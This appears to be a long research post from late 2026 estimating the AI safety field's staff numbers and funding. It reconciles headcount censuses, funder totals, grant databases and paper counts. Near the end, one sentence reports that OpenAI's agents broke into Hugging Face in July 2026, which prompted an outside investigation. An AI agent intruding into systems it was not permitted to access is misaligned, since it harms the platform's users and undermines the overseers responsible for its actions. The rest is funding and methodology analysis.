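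Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation's staff rose steadily from zero, and the fitted growth rate was 28% a year. The 2025 table implies that technical FTEs grew from 386 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 16% a year, but the 386 is probably too high because many organisations have hired since 2022. Starting from the original 2022 estimate of 300 gives 26% a year, but that estimate is probably too low because the earlier count missed so many groups. The true rate since 2022 is likely to be between 16% and 26% a year.

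The same assumption affects the most recent years. If an existing organisation hires 20 people, the method adds them to every year since its founding, so the curve rises only when someone starts a new organisation. Technical organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs in the table, those founded in 2024 have 83, and those founded in 2025 have 24. When a reader thought the curve was starting to flatten, McAleese replied that 2025 wasn't over and that some of the year's new organisations were still missing. That is probably part of the explanation, but the curve would also flatten in a year when few people founded organisations, even if existing ones hired quickly.

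For non-technical work, the post reports that a straight line fits the data well and that growth is about 30% a year. But linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage rate falls over time. The 30% matches the compound rate for growth from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025. The 10 FTEs in 2010 are DeepMind's 2025 governance staff, counted as if they had all been there since the company was founded. Counting one person in 2010 instead of ten would raise the rate to 51%. Starting from the 294 non-technical FTEs that the table implies for 2022 gives a more useful figure of 18% a year.

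Google Scholar profiles provide a separate check, because researchers can list their interests on them. In 2022 McAleese found 45 people who listed AI governance, and by 2025 there were more than 300. The increase suggests that the field has grown considerably, though some of these people may already have been doing the same work under another name.

The post also compares the new total with the 2022 model's forecast of 484 technical FTEs in 2025. The actual count was 120 higher, but the first list had left out 143 people at older organisations, so the field may not have grown faster than predicted.

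### People outside safety organisations

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the census most thoroughly. The table lists 10 FTEs at CHAI, but the researcher put the figure at about 18. The researcher's main objection was that the census counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many others who do safety research, especially in universities. McAleese agreed that the total was only a proxy for the size of the field. A typical person missed by the census would be a self-described language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. McAleese suggested adding an "other" category for such people. The CHAI researcher replied that some of the missing people work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label.

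About 130 of the 604 technical FTEs belong to university groups, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) and the MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group (10). Papers suggest that universities do a much larger share of the research than this. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a known safety organisation or funder behind fewer than a sixth of the safety papers it counted in 2026. The headcount can't simply be multiplied by six to correct for this, because many of those papers are by people who write about safety only occasionally, and many employees of safety organisations never write conference papers.

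*The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's study of published articles, also lists universities among the largest producers of AI safety research, including Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. It ranks China second among countries, even though it covers only articles with an English title or abstract. China's share of AI safety research is smaller than its share of all AI research.

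The census's technical table lists only one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or less than 2% of the total. The CHAI researcher pointed out that many others were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. Readers in China, or those hoping to work with Chinese researchers, would learn very little from this table. The non-technical table covers China better, with four organisations and 35 FTEs, although ten of those FTEs belong to the network with no staff.

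One reader noticed that each new count had raised the estimates for earlier years, and wondered if the current count might be too low by 50–100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. That range is probably too high, because part of the revision came from the change in how McAleese calculated past staff numbers. The current count is still very likely too low, because it leaves out many university researchers.

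Some non-technical figures are too high. The table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies everything from AI ethics to the humanities. Someone who works there estimated that about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, which would be about six people, compared with four in the 2022 count. McAleese offered to lower the estimate. The same person expected similar problems at other organisations with a broad remit, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

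Together, these corrections could remove most of the apparent rise in non-technical work's share of the field, from 24% in the 2022 count to 45% in the 2025 count. If only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and CSET belong in the census, the non-technical total falls from 489 to 433, and its share to 42%. Adding the missing university researchers would lower the share further. With twice as many technical researchers and the lower non-technical total, it would be 26%. The number of people in governance and advocacy has certainly grown, but it is much less certain that their share has.

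Trainees are another large group that hardly appears in the census. By one estimate, research fellowships in AI safety will produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of FTEs in the whole census. Most fellowships last part of a year, so these graduates would count as far fewer FTEs. A programme with 100 fellows for three months provides 25 FTEs over the year. A census would count all 100 fellows in the middle of the programme but none of them a month after it ended.

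### The 2026 mapping for MATS

In spring 2026, MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety and to work out or estimate its headcount and annual spending. The contractor used almost entirely public information and covered research, policy, training and any other way an organisation might contribute. MATS owns the dataset, and the contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, therefore give no total for the field, but they describe many individual organisations and the difficulties of counting them.

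The 2025 census omits some of these organisations. One is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that had 34 employees and a likely budget of more than $20 million a year. Only two organisations in McAleese's non-technical table are larger. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which has nine staff, is also missing. Including both would raise the advocacy total from 79 to 122, although some of their staff may have joined after September 2025. The contractor had not heard of Americans for Responsible Innovation before the project and attributed this to paying little attention to policy. People who compile these lists tend to know one part of the field best and can easily miss large organisations in another.

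The contractor also had to decide how to treat groups on the edge of the field. The Human Line Project collects accounts of AI psychosis, in which people develop delusions while using chatbots. The Windfall Trust works on economic policies to spread the benefits of AI. The Buddhism & AI Initiative, which has four members, offers contemplative ideas to AI developers. Other groups design chips that would let governments check how companies use computing power. These chips could be essential to an international agreement on AI, but a search limited to research laboratories and policy institutes might not find the groups working on them.

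People with several posts are easy to overcount. The contractor found one investor, who had funded many safety groups for years, in senior positions at four organisations. Such funders often become leaders or advisers at the organisations they support. Adding up staff pages would count this person four times. Removing duplicate names would give the correct number of people, but counting this person as one FTE could still be far too high if each post takes only a few hours a month. Team pages seldom list how much time people work, so someone would have to ask.

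The same person can also appear in the records of two organisations when one supports the other. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, pays living stipends to some researchers and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants. A researcher who receives one of its stipends may also be listed on a university group's team page. The initiative also supports work on other existential risks, so anyone counting must decide which of its activities concern AI, then check whether the people involved are already listed elsewhere.

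Organisations can leave the field while their staff carry on with similar work. In September 2023 Ought, a charity that did alignment research, transferred most of its staff to Elicit, a new company that makes an AI research assistant. Someone mapping the field could count this as a loss to AI safety, or could still count some of Elicit's staff on the grounds that better research tools help people reason about AI. The contractor expects such judgements to become more common as AI safety becomes an ordinary concern and more organisations give it part of their time. Non-Trivial already gives it an estimated 10–25% of its time, so if it had 20 staff, it would add two to five FTEs to the field.

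## Counting grants for AI safety

Unlike a headcount, grant records show who pays for the work, at least for philanthropy, and how much the field depends on each donor. They are less reliable on what the money buys, and the largest funder's public records are incomplete.

### Who gives

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists 13 funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

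| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
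| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% of the 2026 total. Its giving should more than double, but the other funders' combined giving should grow more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

The 72% share depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public lists, one of $324.3 million from its AI fund and one of $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without the second list, the share would be 67%.

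The 54% is less certain, because it rests on forecasts. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for "catastrophic risks". All of it is probably for AI, since Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately, but if $150 million were for biosecurity, the share would fall to 50%.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least reliable large figure in the table. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

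Forecasts for individual funders can also change a lot within months. In its summer edition, Manifund expected Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to move $350 million in 2026. It got that figure by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. The November figure of $200 million comes from a target in Longview's hiring materials, which Longview has since taken down. Over the same months, the forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million. Coefficient Giving's share changed little, from 56% to 54%, so the overall distribution is more stable than most of the individual forecasts.

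Some money appears in the table twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid out $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026. That could be more than a third of the $7.05 million in Manifund's row for the same period.

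Separate funders can also share a donor. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which until then had relied on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share the same evaluators, expected about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn for its first round. Adding Moskovitz's contributions to Coefficient Giving's billion raises the share only to 56%, but he now provides nearly half the money of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest funder in past years.

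The table omits some smaller sources, such as the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million of grants in 2025, and the Navigation Fund, which once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The Navigation Fund seems never to have paid out that money, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, covers fewer years and shows faster growth. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

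The funder didn't foresee this six months earlier. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated March, Alexander Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, and that staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb far more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026).

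Three organisations account for about $300 million, or 30%, of the grant money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood and Epoch will together spend only about $58 million of this a year.

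Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out much of its AI funding. Manifund counted 75 grants listed for the AI fund in 2026, worth $240.6 million. The list didn't include the grant to Resolution, the new grant to Redwood, or $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Those three grants total at least $240 million, so including them would roughly double the fund's total for the year.

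Delay explains part of the gap, because Coefficient Giving adds grants to its database months after making them. It never lists some grants at all. Totals for earlier years can also change. In the second half of September 2026, the catastrophic risks fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, probably because staff moved grants to another year or category. The number of listed grants also looks low. Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but the AI fund's list for that year has only 189 grants of all kinds.

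According to Berger's letter, the funder's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Subtracting these grants from the September totals for AI leaves the money for security and field-building.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million (27%) | $157 million (45%) |
| Security and field-building | $122 million (73%) | $194 million (55%) |
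| Total | $168 million | $351 million |

The subtraction assumes that both documents mean the same thing by technical AI safety. Neither total covers policy grants, so the table can't show governance's share. But the rise in technical work is too large to be an artefact of differing definitions, and Berger gives a reason for it. In early 2025 the technical team concluded that more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the main shortage was now of money and people, no longer of promising lines of research. The team published a detailed request for proposals and simplified the approval of grants under it.

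The team has since closed that request. According to Muehlhauser, grantmakers wanted time to create new organisations in areas where they hadn't received good applications. A technical area could therefore receive fewer grants in 2026 than in 2025 even if no one thought it had become less promising.

### Trace

Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, lists individual grants from many funders. *Announcing Trace* reported that it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, with more than 4,500 grants, 700 funders and 1,800 recipients. By November it had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants.

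Trace takes its data from about two dozen sources, which Manifund (2026) lists with the date of each one's last update. Software regularly collects data from most of them. Many are funders' grant pages, including those of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the archived site of the FTX Future Fund. Others are the annual tax returns of American nonprofits, announcements by recipients, and Vipul Naik's older Donations List Website. Naik asked Manifund to warn users that nobody has fully vetted that site's data.

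Several of these sources can describe the same grant. A gift from Tallinn, for example, could appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's site, on his own list of donations and in the recipient's announcement. The software has to recognise these entries as one grant, even if the name, date or amount differs.

In Trace, Manifund enters estimates, labelled as such, for funders that don't report their grants. Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund over its lifetime but itemises only 9% of it. It estimates $25 million for the fund in 2026, while Manifund's Bulletin expects $40 million, citing private communications. Such estimates improve the total but reveal almost nothing about what the money paid for. Comparisons between areas are better made without these estimates, though the remaining data come mostly from funders that publish their grants.

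Since launch, about 400 new grants have added $700 million, an average of $1.75 million each, compared with about $0.6 million for the grants listed at launch. A few very large grants or lump-sum estimates probably account for much of the increase.

An AI model assigns most of Trace's cause-area labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Trace also includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, so a wrong label can add a grant to the AI safety total or remove one from it. One wrong label on a $50 million grant could outweigh hundreds of correct labels on $50,000 grants, so the quickest way to check a total is to read the labels on its largest grants.

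### What one funder's grants pay for

Classifying one funder's grants by hand shows how much the count depends on the labels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) suits this because it names the organisations and the amounts. It recommends $34.33 million in total.

The first step is to separate AI from other causes. Some recipients do several kinds of work, so the AI figure is a range. The lower limit, $28.2 million, counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI. The upper limit, $30.6 million, adds the full grants of organisations that do some AI work, in case the money was meant for that. The midpoint is $29.4 million, or about 86% of the total, with a range of 82% to 89%. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million by the same method. The rest went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

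The table divides the AI money by kind of work, counting only grants of at least $500,000. There are 25 grants of that size, and they make up two-thirds of the money. The table leaves out five: SecureBio and SecureDNA (biosecurity), Ovelle Bio (fertility), Metaculus (forecasting on all subjects) and Medronho, which is hard to place. The other 20 total $18.6 million.

| Kind of work | Organisations that belong only here | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
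|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program, FAR AI, METR | $2.8 million | $4.9 million | $3.8 million (21%) |
| Governance, advocacy and AI forecasting | AI Futures Project, AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, CivAI, Encode, Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford China Policy Lab, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $11.6 million | $13.5 million | $12.5 million (67%) |
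| Field-building | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.3 million | $3.1 million | $2.2 million (12%) |

Three organisations each count towards the maximums for two categories. Palisade Research ($1.13 million) runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, largely to inform the public and policymakers, so it could count as technical research or advocacy. PIBBSS ($1.01 million) does research and trains researchers. The Tarbell Center ($0.78 million) trains journalists to cover AI, which could count as field-building or advocacy.

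Governance and advocacy come first by a wide margin however these three are labelled. The label on the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute matters more, because an out-of-date list that still had it under technical research would raise that category's midpoint from 21% to 29%. Counting smaller grants would also raise the midpoint, since several support individual mathematicians and small theory groups.

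Technical research therefore has a much smaller share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations than of Coefficient Giving's grants. This is partly because Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, limits on the speed of AI development and off-switches, all of which need policy work. Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025 were more than four times everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year, so the fund's small technical share doesn't show that technical research is short of money across the field.

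### How the fund decides

The fund's method follows the theory of marginal value unusually closely. For each application, outside evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do. The donor decides how much to defer to each recommender, and software combines these inputs.

Suppose a single recommender has $600,000 to divide between two applications. The first dollar to application A is worth 10 units, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. The first dollar to application B is worth 6 units, and the value falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The best division gives A about $292,000 and B about $308,000, because at that point another dollar to either is worth about 4.2 units. B gets more money even though its first dollar was worth less. The real process has a dozen recommenders who revise their figures as they talk to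 each other, and the donor can adjust the result.

The recommenders work in a main track and two smaller tracks named after freedom and fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) expected the main track to have by far the largest budget in 2026. The software also creates an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's views.

| Track ($ million) | Expected, 2025 | Recommended, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Recommended, 2026 |
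|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6–12 | 15.0 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 14.0 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 1.8 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Average of all recommenders | none | 3.6 | none | 10.4 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.3 | 14–28 | 63.1 |

The tracks describe the recommenders rather than the work, so the last column does not show a decision to spend half the money on freedom. In 2025 the three freedom recommenders directed $14.0 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. Much of the $14.0 million went to general AI safety organisations, including $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $1.0 million for PIBBSS.

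The recommended totals also differ from what the fund pays. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total, or 28%, was in matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money from other donors. In 2026 the fund lowered its published total by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it and warned that more changes might follow. It also withdrew one recommendation.

### Depending on one funder

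Coefficient Giving's size has advantages. A funder that sees most of the field can compare areas and move money to where the next dollar would do the most good, which is how Berger describes the organisation's traditional approach. A dozen funders working separately might all support the same popular project, or each assume another was covering a gap. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and grantees tell it things in confidence that they wouldn't publish. It can also hire a founder and build an organisation where none exists, which takes far more staff time than answering applications.

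It has also had some early successes. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became the training programme MATS. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

When Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers, funding for the field is delayed. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. If the organisation hires one grantmaker fewer than planned, that money usually goes out a year later. At the lower figure, a single unfilled post delays almost as much money as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025.

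One commenter, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The commenter said five established organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, could each use another $10 million. The fund's part-time recommenders spend a month or two on such cases and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this process works, and that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't.

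Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer. More money might do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving could do by spending it elsewhere. The organisation may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its renewal. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff time on his own team would go to planning and creating new organisations, which takes longer than responding to applications.

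The reply gives reasons why both funders can be useful, but it also supports part of the objection. Two of Muehlhauser's reasons, the wish for other donors and the queue for renewals, result from relying on one funder. A second funder with a modest budget could ease both problems by making decisions quickly, even if it were no better at judging projects.

Good judges also disagree, and in a field with one main funder, one team's view can determine whether an organisation grows. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results, the six main-track recommenders directed $46,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the three freedom recommenders directed $1,561,000. The main track also directed $1,423,000 to the biosecurity group SecureDNA, compared with $77,000 from the freedom track. These gaps overstate the disagreement if one group held back because it knew another would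 pay, but they are still large enough to suggest that an organisation's budget can depend heavily on who reviews it.

In the letter, Berger warns against a version of this danger, the trap of the "strategic funder", which thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. The trap becomes harder to avoid as Coefficient Giving creates more of its own grantees, because a project that starts from the funder's strategy is unlikely to test whether the strategy is right.

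Small funders can find projects that a large funder later pays for. In 2023, four people with budgets on Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a technical research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. Manifund chose this success story to raise money for the same programme, so it doesn't show how often such grants fail. But a small funder can afford many failed grants of $143,000 if one recipient grows like this.

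Additional money would therefore probably do more good outside Coefficient Giving than in its budget, as long as different people decide how to spend it. The advantage is greatest for small, early grants and for organisations that need to show independence. It is smallest for very large projects, which few other funders have the staff to investigate or the money to support.

### What new donors may change

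Much more money may be coming. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned, they could generate about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes. Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, put this at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

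Nobody knows how much of the new money would go to AI safety. If 5% did, that would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all 13 funders in the Bulletin together expect to give in 2026. Even 1% would add a fifth to their total.

The new money would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving only if enough of it went through other channels. Suppose the 5% arrived and everyone else's giving stayed at the 2026 level. If none of the new money passed through Coefficient Giving, its share would fall from 54% to 27%. If all of it did, the share would rise to 77%. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth, along with the OpenAI Foundation. In 2025, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. If many donors gave through Coefficient Giving, the field's income would be more secure, but one organisation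 would still choose the projects.

The new wealth would also tie the field's income to the companies it studies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if such work comes to rely on fortunes made from AI shares, a fall in those shares would cut funding for scrutiny just as the need for it grew.

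The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. Donors who hold most of their wealth in one company's shares will have less to give if the price collapses. But if the price collapsed because AI progress had slowed, the need for scrutiny might shrink too. Donors can also protect their giving by selling shares early and putting the money into a foundation. Even if prices never fell, people who gain from a company's success may be reluctant to pay for work that could restrict it.

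When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from companies that their policy grants might affect. This rule doesn't apply to the fortunes of future donors. The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. If other funders did the same, they would be more independent but would give up much of the expected money.

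**Spending the money** may be harder than raising it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, based on the expectation that a great deal of money will arrive soon and that the field has too few organisations to use it. The new fund makes small, fast grants and accepts that many projects will fail. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that a dollar now is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

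Small projects are still short of money. In the summer of 2026, Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 projects, an average of about $30,000 each. It funded about one in 18 of the 581 applications it received. Many of the others may have been weak, but a funder that needs each employee to grant $30 million a year doesn't have time to review them. BlueDot has taken over some of this small grantmaking and had made 1,276 grants by November, worth $9.15 million in total. All of those grants together are tiny compared with the single grant to Resolution, but they may have helped far more people start working in the field.

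## Comparing money with papers in each research direction

Grant totals show how much donors give, but not whether a kind of research has enough money for the work being done. Comparing the money for each research direction with the number of papers about it can help check this. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, makes this comparison on the largest scale so far. It records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, covering 129 people and organisations and 18 directions. An event can be a grant, a paper, a new law or the founding of an organisation. Each event is listed with a year, a direction, a source and a confidence rating. The paper counts come from a separate search of arXiv, a server where AI researchers post their work.

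Three notable results look much weaker once money missing from the dataset is included: interpretability has 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict, money for governance rose 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, and governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023.

The author warns that the events are a poor measure of activity. The author searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the record count of 24 organisations founded in 2024 is partly the result of a better search.

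### Four kinds of money

| Kind of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants | $763.6 million | 79 entries, each with a funder and an amount |
| Funders' yearly totals | $304.5 million (Open Philanthropy), $3.6 million (Long-Term Future Fund) | Everything the funder is recorded as giving to AI safety each year |
| Venture capital | $268.5 million | Investments in five start-ups |
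| Pledges, budgets and estimates | No total | Promises, organisations' annual budgets and guesses at the whole field's spending |

The Genealogy never adds these figures together, because the same money could be counted up to four times. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $10.7 million in 2022. That money is an itemised grant and part of Open Philanthropy's yearly total, and it would also appear in Redwood's budget and in any estimate of the field's spending that year.

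Yearly totals can safely replace itemised grants for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. With itemised grants for all other funders, the total is about $889 million, excluding venture capital.

Some of the "itemised" grants are actually yearly totals or programme budgets. The $144.0 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the sum of its yearly totals for 2020–2025, which include grants to other causes. The fund gave $42.3 million in 2023, but McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that only about $30 million went to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund's itemised grants come to $6.4 million, more than its supposed yearly totals, so at least one of those figures must be incomplete. Many government entries are programme budgets covering several years, and some of that money may not have reached anyone yet.

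### What the FTX Future Fund promised and paid

The Genealogy compares the FTX Future Fund's $18.7 million in traced AI safety grants with $160 million that it mistakes for a launch pledge. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund announced plans in February 2022 to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million across all its causes by 1 September.

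By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, but only 76 of them, worth about $20 million, were for AI. McAleese estimates that its AI safety grants had reached about $32 million by August. On that estimate, the Genealogy traced about 58% of the fund's AI safety money, not the 12% that its own comparison suggests.

An awarded grant may never reach its recipient. The FTX Future Fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global problems, but its board turned the money down. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's leaders resigned and said they would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

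Some recipients also had to worry about money they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers asked a court to make the Center for AI Safety disclose its dealings with the exchange, which had given it $6.5 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation. The deadline for new claims against grantees passed only in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

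A failed grant can also lead to a new one. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help people change careers after they lost FTX funding. Adding the original awards to this money would overstate how much those people received.

### Venture capital in safety start-ups

The $268.5 million of venture capital went to Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer ($50 million), Goodfire ($50 million), Gray Swan ($40 million) and Lakera ($20 million). Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which received two-thirds of the money, mainly sell products that protect companies' AI systems from attack. That work overlaps with AI safety, but a reader concerned with loss of control might count little of it as safety work.

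Goodfire is closer to the field's usual research. It works on interpretability, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A* describes a team that includes researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Genealogy counts that round but omits the next one, which also falls within the period it covers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026) announces that the company raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Adding this round brings the venture total to $418.5 million and raises interpretability's share from 19% to 48%.

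The total also depends on which companies count as safety start-ups. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, about 16 times what its Future Fund gave to AI safety. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, but it also builds and sells some of the most capable AI models. Including that investment would nearly triple the Genealogy's venture total, and most of the extra money would have paid for work other than safety.

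### What the directions receive and publish

| Direction | Itemised grants | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | not given | not given |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | not given | not given |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 69 | 657 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | none | 25 | 1,777 |
| All AI safety | $763.6 million | 351 | 3,813 |

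The Genealogy doesn't give yearly paper counts for evaluations, but its comparison of money with papers puts evaluations close to the field's average. A paper count would mean little for field-building.

The author counts the money for the government institutes in Canada ($36.5 million) and Australia ($19.7 million) and for the European AI Office ($9.8 million) under evaluations, but counts the £100 million (about $125 million) for the British taskforce under field-building. Moving the British money to evaluations would put evaluations ahead of field-building, at $221.7 million to $201.1 million.

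Almost all of the evaluations money arrived in 2024 and 2025, but less of it has been spent than it appears, because Canada's sum covers five years and Australia's covers four. Government institutes account for 79% of the total.

To count papers, the author searched titles and abstracts for several phrases per direction, within chosen subject categories. The count depends heavily on the phrases used. Searching for the single word "interpretability" returned many ordinary machine learning papers, and dropping it cut that direction's count severalfold. A search for work on truthfulness mostly found papers about factual errors in language models, so the author left those results out of the field's total.

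The bottom row of the table comes from the combined search that counts each paper once. The number of safety papers in that search grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Interpretability papers grew between nine- and tenfold, roughly in line with the field.

### Is interpretability short of money?

The factor of 37 is P / (r × M), where P is the number of papers in the direction, M is its grant funding in dollars, and r is the number of papers per dollar across the whole field. A factor of 1 means the direction has as many papers as expected from its grants at the field-wide rate.

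The interpretability counts for 2020–2025 add up to 1,223 papers, so a factor of 36.9 implies that an average direction would have produced about 33 papers from $1.04 million.

That $1.04 million is far too low, even as a total for grants alone. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, $2.64 million over four years for interpretability work led by Nora Belrose. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records $1.10 million for David Bau's research, which had already received $562,128. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* records another $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger. These four grants total $5.04 million. Including them reduces the factor from 37 to between 6 and 8, depending on whether the original figure already contains any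 of the smaller grants.

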